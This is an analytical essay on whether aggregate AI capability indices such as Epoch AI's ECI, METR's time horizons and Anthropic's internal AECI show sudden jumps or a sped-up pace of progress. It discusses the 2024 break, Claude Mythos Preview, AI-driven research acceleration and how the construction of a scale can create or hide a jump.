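Suppose the difficulties of the 1,000 tasks are spread evenly from 100 to 200, and capability rises by 14 points a year. Models then master about 140 tasks a year, or nearly three a week. Even if each task goes from impossible to easy within days, the total rises steadily by 14 percentage points a year. If new models come out every six months, each can do about 70 tasks that its predecessor could not, but a chart of the total shows no unusual jump.

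The total can jump if many tasks have similar difficulties. In the last column below, 300 of the tasks have a difficulty of 150, and the other 700 are spread evenly as before. Every task has a steep slope of 2.

| Capability | One task of difficulty 150 | Total, all tasks spread evenly | Total, 300 tasks at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 2% | 48% | 34% |
| 149 | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
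| 151 | 88% | 51% | 62% |
| 152 | 98% | 52% | 66% |

Over these four points of capability, the evenly spread total rises by 4 percentage points and the other by about 32.

A shared skill can have the same effect. If 300 tasks all require a certain answer format, none of them will show what a model knows until it has learned that format. Something close to this happened with MMLU, and an index consisting mostly of multiple-choice exams could have jumped when models learned to pick a letter. But a model can also learn different formats at different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when one model learned to answer questions about the same facts in different formats. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it needed 868,000 for multiple-choice questions with a negation.

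One surprising result among dozens of benchmarks has a limited effect on the ECI, even though the ECI is not a plain average. A single ability may be tested by only a few questions within one benchmark, and an ability that no benchmark covers has no effect on the ECI.

A smooth index is therefore weak evidence that no particular ability will arrive suddenly. Suppose someone thinks abilities are equally likely to arrive mostly gradually or mostly abruptly at scattered times, and expects a smooth index with 99% probability in the first case and 95% in the second. Seeing a smooth index should raise their probability of gradual arrival only from 50% to 51%.

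The smooth index is much better evidence that hundreds of the tasks it covers did not become feasible at once. Even that applies only to the levels of difficulty that models have already passed, because harder tasks could be closer together in difficulty.

Someone worried about a specific ability, such as breaking into computer networks, would learn more by dividing the task into steps and measuring how reliably models complete each one, or by fine-tuning today's models on the task to see how close they are to doing it. Both methods require someone to think of the ability first. Wei and colleagues' examples included tasks that nobody had deliberately trained the models to do.

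## Have aggregate measures of AI capability jumped?

Aggregate measures can rise steadily while single abilities appear suddenly, but the rate at which they rise has also changed. The best score on the public ECI began to climb about twice as fast in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic reported another upward bend in its internal version of the index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend on the public one. The evidence for the 2024 change is fairly strong, but the two later results are harder to classify.

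### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues found the 2024 change by fitting two straight lines to the frontier scores instead of one. The slope rose in spring 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on their scale, a gap that would take about three years to cover at the earlier rate and about a year and a half at the later one.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with ECI scores up to December 2025, using the 17 models that had set a record. Of 5,000 possible dates for the break, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The index rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for this ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

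Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also applied two criteria that penalise extra parameters. It resampled the data 2,000 times, and two lines did better than one in 90% of the samples on one criterion and about 80% on the other. This supports a real change in the scores, but the way the index is built might have contributed, so the models themselves did not necessarily change. In METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

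If reasoning models caused the speed-up in ECI scores, the break should not fall in spring. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, about three weeks after the end of the interval. The break probably appears early because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet there. If scores jump and then rise faster, connected lines can reach the higher level only by getting steeper before the jump, so the fit shows the jump as an earlier change in slope.

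### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI made a broader comparison that allowed for jumps as well as bends. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures. The simplest was a straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models and one for all other models, and the two lines did not have to meet. A third used a program to determine whether to add a break. The remaining five curved upwards by different amounts. The one that curved the most was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

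A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore ranked the curves by their average error in cross-validation, which tests a curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the models released by June 2024 and measured how well each one predicted the scores of the next six months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this until the end of the data.

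Epoch AI's main conclusions held when it left out individual models to see whether another curve would then fit best. They also held when it repeated the analysis with only the main numbered releases, and with daily values filled in between releases. It ran these last two checks because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index of results on WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit best across these three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

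Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Those curves contain no jump or break, so the study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that the speedup was sudden.

The two-line description also relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI drew the division in 2026, when reasoning models were known to have been important. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn it. The three measures are also not independent, since the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizons. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

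On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in recent training. If that is why WeirdML shows no speed-up, the speed-up was less general than it appears from the other three measures. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

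### The size of the 2024 jump

Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models rise by 14 and 6 points a year, respectively (on data from 1 September 2026). On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. On this fit, the level jumped by 4.7 points in 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace, and the slope became a little over twice as steep.

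The same lines help explain the early break date. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-mini. A fit that forces the lines to meet has to put the break near that crossing.

The jump would have been hard to recognise at first. o1-mini scored 136.6, within the range that Epoch AI's fit gives for the next non-reasoning model (up to 137.7). In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, about 16 months ahead of the non-reasoning line and well above its range. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, came out two months after o1 and scored five points less. This suggests that the new training methods mattered more than the passage of time, although the two models also differed in other ways.

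### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's index

The most disputed case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Its system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, introduced the AECI, an adaptation of Epoch AI's method. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks connect the public results to the internal ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

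Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two lines to the scores of its own record-setting models and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint between the lines, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The 67.4 figure covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

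Some simple arithmetic shows why the breakpoint matters so much. If the later line runs from the old trend at the breakpoint to the newest model, then

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of the old trend ÷ months since the breakpoint)

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through earlier Anthropic models. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so the lead is about five months. The table compares the ratio produced by a lead of this size that never grows with the ratio produced by a lasting doubling of the pace.

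| Months since the breakpoint | Ratio after a level jump of five months | Ratio if the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 2 |

A single surprising model can therefore produce a larger ratio than a real doubling if the breakpoint is recent enough. The ratio shrinks over time after a level jump but stays high after a slope change. In April 2026, nobody could tell the two apart, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

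Mythos Preview's lead was also uncertain, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it and few could measure its score precisely. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how the ratio changed. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend at the time. The upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly across these changes.

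Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, scored about 1.0 point above the earlier trend, a lead of less than a month and within the error bars. This fits a level jump specific to Mythos Preview better than a faster pace across the company. But Opus 4.7 did not set a record, so it leaves the slope ratio unchanged, and it came too soon to benefit much from any help researchers got from Mythos Preview.

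### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI development, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave four reasons for not attributing the bend to AI.

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews in which the people who made the identifiable advances said they had done so without significant help from AI. Anthropic kept the details secret because they could help competitors, though it gave outside reviewers more information. Readers of the system card have to trust Anthropic's account, even though the company has an interest in the answer.

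Anthropic also argued that the index can't measure what Mythos Preview itself will contribute, because any acceleration in building it came from the models available at the time. That is correct, but it offers limited reassurance, because if weaker models had already sped up the work, a stronger one would probably speed it up more.

The third reason is that higher staff productivity does not speed up research proportionally. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (a geometric mean of widely varying answers). But research also requires computing power to test ideas at scale, which AI does not multiply. Anthropic estimated that the effect on overall progress was below 2×, and that reaching 2× would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

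These figures imply an approximate formula. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of productivity,

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)ᵉ

and a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles progress, then e is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by only about 1.3 times.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the fourfold figure because software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He cites an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and estimates that this would speed up overall progress about 1.2 times. These numbers imply an exponent of about 0.4, at which Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress 1.7 times. Anthropic and Todd therefore disagree about both the productivity gain and its effect on progress, but their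 figures give similar overall speed-ups of 1.3 and 1.2 times. Both are well below the slope ratios in the system card. The models that helped to build Mythos Preview were also weaker, so AI assistance is unlikely to explain most of the bend.

Anthropic's last reason is that early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview proved overstated when it followed up on them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection problem, because it followed up only on positive claims.

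### On trend or months ahead?

Outside analysts disagreed about whether there had been a jump. Todd wrote that on Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months. Epoch AI had not released a score for it on the public index, but outsiders estimated about 161, which was roughly on trend. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that this estimate was not independent evidence, because it came from converting Anthropic's scores to the public scale. The conversion also added OpenAI's and Google's models to the comparison, and these had been ahead of Anthropic's.

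Todd considered several explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up with its competitors. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. Models might be learning general skills for long tasks, which would make further progress faster, or AI might be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, catching up, or extra compute, none of which implies a lasting change in the slope.

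Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 offer some support for catching up:

| Anthropic model | Release | ECI score | Frontier trend | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 147.1 | 3.4 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | 3.7 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | 1.8 months behind |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | two weeks ahead |

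Between November and June, Anthropic gained about four months on the trend, so a line through its models alone would bend upwards, but the line for the frontier as a whole did not. Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were slightly above it, well within the normal variation. No model then beat Fable 5's score before September, by which time the trend line had risen to 165. Twelve weeks without a record is not unusual, as there had been two gaps of more than three months since 2024. But the public index showed no sign of a lasting change in pace that summer.

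### Anthropic's pace after a year

By autumn 2026, there were enough later models to test whether the bend in Anthropic's own trend had lasted. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, the AECI had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

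Under the slope ratio formula, a ratio of 1.9 after twelve months means a lead of about eleven months over the old trend, compared with Mythos Preview's five months in April. If the estimate is right, the lead grew, which indicates a slope change. At the bottom of the interval, a ratio of 1.5, the lead would be six months, only one month more than Mythos Preview's, and a level jump in April followed by ordinary progress would explain nearly all of that lead. The comparison is rough because METR and Anthropic did not fit the earlier trend to the same data.

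Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, the evidence that the slope changed is stronger for Anthropic than for the field as a whole.

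*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That counts against one of Todd's explanations, at least for the year as a whole. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. This is compatible with what Anthropic said in April about the work behind Mythos Preview.

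If 80% of the extra pace comes from AI, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.8, just short of the doubling that Anthropic's policy sets as a threshold. These numbers are uncertain enough that people can reasonably disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's ability to accelerate internal research as in line with current trends. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision that its November model had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

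Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the evidence it saw often had several plausible interpretations.

### The records of autumn 2026

The public index began to rise again in the autumn. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first. Fable 5.1's score was two points higher than in Lee's earlier fit, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress at the frontier pace.

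In the November fit, Bogaart and colleagues scored GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, at 174. Astra had entered the index after 1 September, so the record rose five points within about ten weeks. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that rise would have taken a little over four months.

That makes Fable 5.2 a candidate for a level jump, but its lead over the trend is uncertain. In Epoch AI's September fit, the 90% range for the next frontier model in early November reached about six points above the trend line, equal to five months of progress, so a lead within that range would not be very surprising. The best models' scores also had 90% intervals about six points wide.

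Other kinds of tests suggest that the improvement was real. METR (2026) examined an early version of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on a task in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

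OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two as the top models on the ECI. Because two companies reached the same level, a fluke in the scoring of one model is a less likely explanation. But both models arrived in the same month, so they provide little evidence about the slope. If the new lead persists without growing, the trend of 14 points a year would put a frontier model at 181 six months after Fable 5.2, up from 174. A score well above 181, in the same fit, would suggest a faster pace, and a score several points below it would suggest that Fable 5.2 had just arrived early.

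### Time horizons at the edge of the scale

METR's time horizon also covers this period, but it became less precise just as the question of a jump became interesting. On METR's original task set, the record rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months.

On the enlarged set, the record then more than doubled in ten weeks, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the rise was too uncertain to classify as a jump of either kind. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months, and overlaps widely with the interval for Opus 4.5. Todd noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

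Todd used the relation between the AECI and earlier time horizons to predict that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and 6 hours at 80%. METR could not test the 50% prediction directly, because the longest task in its set at the time took people about 30 hours. The 80% prediction was easier to test, and it too would have meant six months of progress in two months. Time horizons had become even harder to measure by Kinniment and colleagues' November update.

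## Can the way a measure is built create or hide a jump?

Anyone who says that AI progress sped up in 2024 assumes that a one-point gain on the ECI represents about as much improvement at 145 as at 125. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody has shown this for the ECI or any other measure of AI capability, and that a change in the tests may explain some of the speed-up. A real jump in capability can also go undetected if the available tests are too easy to measure it.

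### Order, distance and zero

Numbers on a scale can carry more or less information, depending on how freely one could swap them for other numbers without losing anything.

| Scale | Numbers one could use instead | Example | Claims that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any others in the same order | Places in a race | A is ahead of B |
| Interval | m × old number + c, with m above zero | Degrees Celsius | A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C |
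| Ratio | m × old number, with m above zero | Running times | A took twice as long as B |

Saying that progress has sped up requires at least an interval scale. Suppose four models come out a year apart and score 100, 110, 120 and 130. If the scores are only ordinal, 100, 105, 115 and 135 would be equally valid, and the pace of progress would then double every year. Scores of 100, 120, 130 and 135 would also be valid, and progress would then slow down.

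Some claims about timing stay true after such changes. If one developer reaches another's score nine months later, the lag is nine months on any scale that keeps the order of scores. But a model's lead over the frontier trend can change with the scale, because calculating it requires extending a straight line, and a line that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

Judging the size of an improvement from a test score takes two steps, one from the score to the skill that the test measures and one from that skill to whatever people care about. Scores can rank people fairly well even if both steps are loose, but they show the size of a difference only if both are almost exact. As Lewis points out, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better. Sprint times are on a ratio scale, and faster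 footballers tend to be better footballers, but someone who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

### The curve that sets the size of a point

The ECI uses an S-curve to convert benchmark scores into capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% puts it level, and 88% puts it two units above. Going from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice the improvement of going from 27% to 50%. This ratio depends on the curve's shape, and a straight line from 0% to 100% would make it about 1.7 (38 ÷ 23).

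The S-curve and the straight line differ more near the top. On the S-curve, going from 85% to 95% counts three times as much as going from 50% to 60%, while on the straight line the two gains count equally. Ho and colleagues fitted both shapes to their data, and they fit about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the straight line, and similar results in cross-validation.

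Data can sometimes show which curve to use, as it did in chess. Elo ratings originally used a curve based on the normal distribution, which predicted too few upsets, so chess officials switched to the logistic curve. Lewis thinks that scores near 0% and 100% on AI benchmarks are too noisy for a similar test. But he doesn't think the choice of curve is a serious problem as long as every benchmark uses the same one. A different curve would change the sizes of particular gaps but not the general picture of steady improvement.

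His more serious objection concerns the assumption that all benchmarks do share one shape. The ECI lets each benchmark have its own difficulty and slope, which shift and stretch the curve but cannot otherwise bend it. Suppose instead that every benchmark b has an increasing curve of its own:

score = f_b(capability)

Now take any increasing function h and relabel every model's capability:

new capability = h(capability)

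new curve for benchmark b = f_b(h⁻¹(new capability))

Every predicted score stays the same, because the new curves undo the relabelling. But the relabelling function h can stretch or squeeze the top of the scale, so a steady trend can become an accelerating one without fitting the data any worse. The data then determine only the order of the models. Mokken scaling, a version of IRT, makes weaker assumptions and estimates only this order, not the distances between models.

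Better questions would not necessarily help. Lewis relays a complaint by the psychologist Joel Michell that if every question has a sharp threshold, so that all models above it succeed and all models below it fail, the results rank the models perfectly but don't show how far apart they are. The ECI's distances come from models near a benchmark's difficulty getting some questions right and others wrong. If this partial success is mostly measurement error, it is an odd basis for a unit of capability.

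On Ho and colleagues' scale, a version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore more than 50% larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis argues that the distances between scores come from the assumptions of the fit, so there was little reason to expect them to match anyone's impression.

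### Minutes or doublings

METR's time horizon can have the same problems. Although minutes are on a ratio scale, minutes of human work need not be proportional to capability. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. (METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 differs a little between versions of its task set.) The 426-minute increase is larger than the increase from zero to Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have brought more progress than all earlier work on AI.

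On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight doublings from one minute to 293 minutes. That is still fast for ten weeks, but not absurd.

Any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in a little over one doubling time than in all the time before. A linear chart in minutes will therefore always seem to show an unprecedented jump at its right-hand edge. A logarithmic chart shows a jump only if the growth factor is unusual.

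Lewis suggests a reason to prefer the logarithmic version. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them:

time needed ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Studies of how long people take to answer test questions find roughly this pattern. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its recruits on tasks taken from METR's code, though few people would call them ten times as able. If the formula is right, each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in ability, and a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people.

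Someone could still reasonably prefer minutes, because employers pay by the hour and a system that handles tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. Lewis accepts that either reading fits the numbers.

The choice of scale can also make progress seem to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons without taking logarithms. They used 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and found that growth had begun to slow on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of its data and found steady exponential growth.

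The S-curve's average squared error, measured in minutes, was 27, compared with 340 for METR's line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct, because METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence. A 20% miss is one minute on a five-minute horizon and 30 minutes on a 150-minute horizon, so the larger miss counts 900 times as much when squared.

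Ge and colleagues used their curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a better one. Results from later models have ruled the curve out. An S-curve that starts from zero is at half its maximum when growth begins to slow. The record in June 2025 was o3's 1 hour 32 minutes, so the curve would level off at around three or four hours. Even the lower end of Opus 4.6's 95% interval is above that.

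### Reasoning tests for reasoning models

An index can also bend because its tests change. Suppose models have two skills, knowledge and reasoning, which improve by 6 and 14 points a year. Researchers test knowledge until year 2, then switch to reasoning tests and link the two series.

| Year | Knowledge | Reasoning | Linked index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 114 | 106 |
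| 2 | 112 | 128 | 112 |
| 3 | 118 | 142 | 126 |
| 4 | 124 | 156 | 140 |

The index rises more than twice as fast in year 2, although neither skill improved faster. The real ECI changes its mix of tests gradually and fits all the scores together, so any such effect would be less clear-cut.

Lewis thinks that something like this may have happened in 2024. Reasoning models arrived that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other multi-step work, which reasoning models are good at. As Lewis puts it, "you start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". If the new benchmarks favoured the new models, he expects the effect to show up in the fit both as higher estimated capability for the models and as steeper slopes for the benchmarks.

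In Lewis's analysis of the ECI's benchmarks, those released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The fit he examined included a mild penalty that pulls slopes down, and without that penalty the ratio is about 2.

METR's time horizon also began growing faster in 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes as consistent with the change in the ECI. *METR time horizons now 10x year* raises the possibility that METR's faster trend comes from its choice of tasks, and uses the ECI as a check. Lewis believes both measures might have the same flaw, in which case checking one against the other would be of little use.

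METR's collection combines very short software tasks, roughly the easiest quarter, with longer ones. A longer task is a chain of small steps that all have to succeed, so the same improvement in a model raises the success rate more on long tasks than on short ones. Models that improve at a constant pace would therefore gain slowly on the short tasks and then faster on the long ones. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete does start to rise faster at around 25%, close to where the longer tasks begin.

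When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25%. METR fits one curve to all of a model's results, and removing failures on short tasks makes that curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length. Because the measure fell when the model did better, it is probably combining two kinds of test that need different curves.

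The other two of the four measures that Epoch AI compared also fit this explanation. The mathematics index sped up, and its only main benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the others. WeirdML did not speed up, and it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no join between benchmarks. But Epoch AI's own explanations for WeirdML fit equally well.

### How much of the speed-up could the tests explain?

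Epoch AI treats the absolute slope of the ECI trend as meaningless, since the size of a point is a convention, but holds that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. This can be true even if not every point represents exactly the same amount of progress. The measured pace more than doubled with reasoning models. If the true pace had stayed constant, a point after the change would have to represent less than half as much progress as a point before it, so a slightly uneven scale could not account for the whole increase.

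Lewis's slopes do not show a distortion of that size. The ECI converts the same gain in benchmark score into fewer points of capability when the benchmark is steeper, so steeper benchmarks don't by themselves raise a model's ECI score. They raise it only if the fit attributes to the models part of a gain that it should have attributed to the benchmarks. The slopes show what the fit attributed to the benchmarks, but not how much it wrongly attributed to the models. The penalty on slopes is one possible cause of this error, but its effect is probably small, since switching to Epoch AI's Bayesian fit, which handles slopes differently, barely changed the stronger models' scores.

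Lewis acknowledges that the evidence is weak. He says the argument affirms the consequent, because the theory predicts steeper slopes but other theories do too. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case the fit has handled them correctly. Or the older ones may look shallow because most models in the data score close to the maximum on them. Lewis did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone because he expected the smaller samples to be too noisy.

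Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, and the overall rate of improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of runs. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few odd benchmarks. But this check doesn't address Lewis's point, because a random subset contains roughly the same mixture of old and new tests as the whole.

They also compared benchmarks that major developers report results on with benchmarks that developers ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. So training for well-known tests probably did not create much of the trend. However, both groups contained only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so this comparison can't show a difference between old and new tests either.

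The competing explanations predict different patterns. If the bend comes from a join between easy and hard tests, every developer's models should appear to improve faster once they pass the same level of capability, even if they reach it a year late. If it comes from a new training method, the bend should appear when a developer adopts that method, whatever level its models have reached. Frontier data cannot separate the two explanations, because every model that set a record in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. It would help to refit the index using only benchmarks that existed before each model came out, or to use a set of benchmarks with similar slopes on both sides of the break.

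A real speed-up still seems more likely than not. To explain it away, the scale would have to be distorted more than twofold, and no one has found a distortion that large. OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT-4.5 also scored below o1 despite coming out later. Stretching the scale cannot reverse their order, though choosing different tests might. The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence, and the published intervals for it do not account for the possibility that the tests changed what the index measures.

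### False alarms

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until 2027 and then rose at two, four or eight times the old pace, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Using only the resulting scores, the method estimated the models' capabilities, fitted a bent line to the frontier and flagged an acceleration if the later slope was sufficiently larger than the earlier one.

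With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all the models accelerated. Noise mattered most, and increasing it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling.

The method also raised many alarms about nothing. In simulations without any acceleration it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose that the chance of a real doubling in some period is 10%, and that the method never misses one. An alarm then raises the probability only to

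0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%

Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence. Applying their method to the real data, they measured a 1.95-fold increase in the pace in 2024. This was just under the twofold threshold they had set, so the best-documented acceleration in the field did not trigger an alarm.

The simulations were also easier than real data because each simulated model had a single capability, so the tests could not shift from measuring one skill to measuring another. The simulations show how well the method handles noise, but they have no bearing on Lewis's objection.

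### When the tests are too easy

A jump in an AI's capability can go unnoticed if it was already close to the top of the available benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a simplified model of the ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. At the frontier pace, the uncertainty is equivalent to about three weeks of progress at the lower score and more than three months at the higher one.

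The S-curve explains the difference. If p is the expected score, then

uncertainty in capability ≈ noise in the score ÷ (slope × p × (1 − p))

The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same noise causes about five times as much uncertainty at 95%. At 98%, the score that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark, the formula gives an uncertainty of almost 10 points, or eight months. This estimate depends on the assumption about noise. The current ECI fit assumes that noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, which would reduce the uncertainty to about 3 points.

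The uncertainty is often larger above the estimate than below it, because a score near the maximum is stronger evidence against a weak model than against a much stronger one. In one fit, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval extending 2.5 points down to 151.5 and 4.4 points up to 158.4. A jump in level equal to four months of progress could fit within the upper part of that interval.

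The fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of harder benchmarks at first. The first model to do well on one may then be rated too highly, which would look like a jump until other models have taken the test and the difficulty estimate comes down. The fit already revises the difficulty when the first good score arrives, which limits the error.

Comparing one period with another also requires benchmarks on which both old and new models score in the useful range. Epoch AI said the shortage of such benchmarks was the main limit on what it could conclude from its study of four measures.

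### Release dates and record-setters

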